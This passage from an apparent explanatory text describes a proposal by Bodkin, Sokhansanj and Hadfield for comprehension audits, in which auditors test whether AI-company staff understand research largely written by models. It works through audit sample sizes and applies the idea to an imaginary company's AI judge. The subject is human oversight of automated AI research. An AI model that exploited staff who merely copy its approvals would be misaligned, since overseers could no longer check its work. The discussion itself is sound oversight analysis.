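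Staff can also give verdicts on things they don't understand. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose testing whether staff at the leading AI companies, where models now write most of the code, understand the research they are responsible for. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research and question the people responsible, as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff could use AI tools to find and display material but not to answer. For every important question about the design, the code or the process, at least one of them would have to show thorough understanding. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the problem was fixed.

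If a quarter of all projects would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits would catch at least one with a probability of

$$1 - 0.75^{17} \approx 99\%$$

If only 5% would fail, the auditors would need 90. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading AI company with such a requirement, so there are no results yet.

The imaginary company could try a small version by asking whoever approved the answer about the Portuguese flat to explain which country's rules apply and why. A poor explanation would suggest that the person had merely copied the AI judge's approval, though a good one wouldn't prove the answer right. Bodkin and colleagues don't expect staff to explain a model's behavior better than the rest of the industry can, so a team could pass the audit without being able to say why its AI judge approves certain answers.
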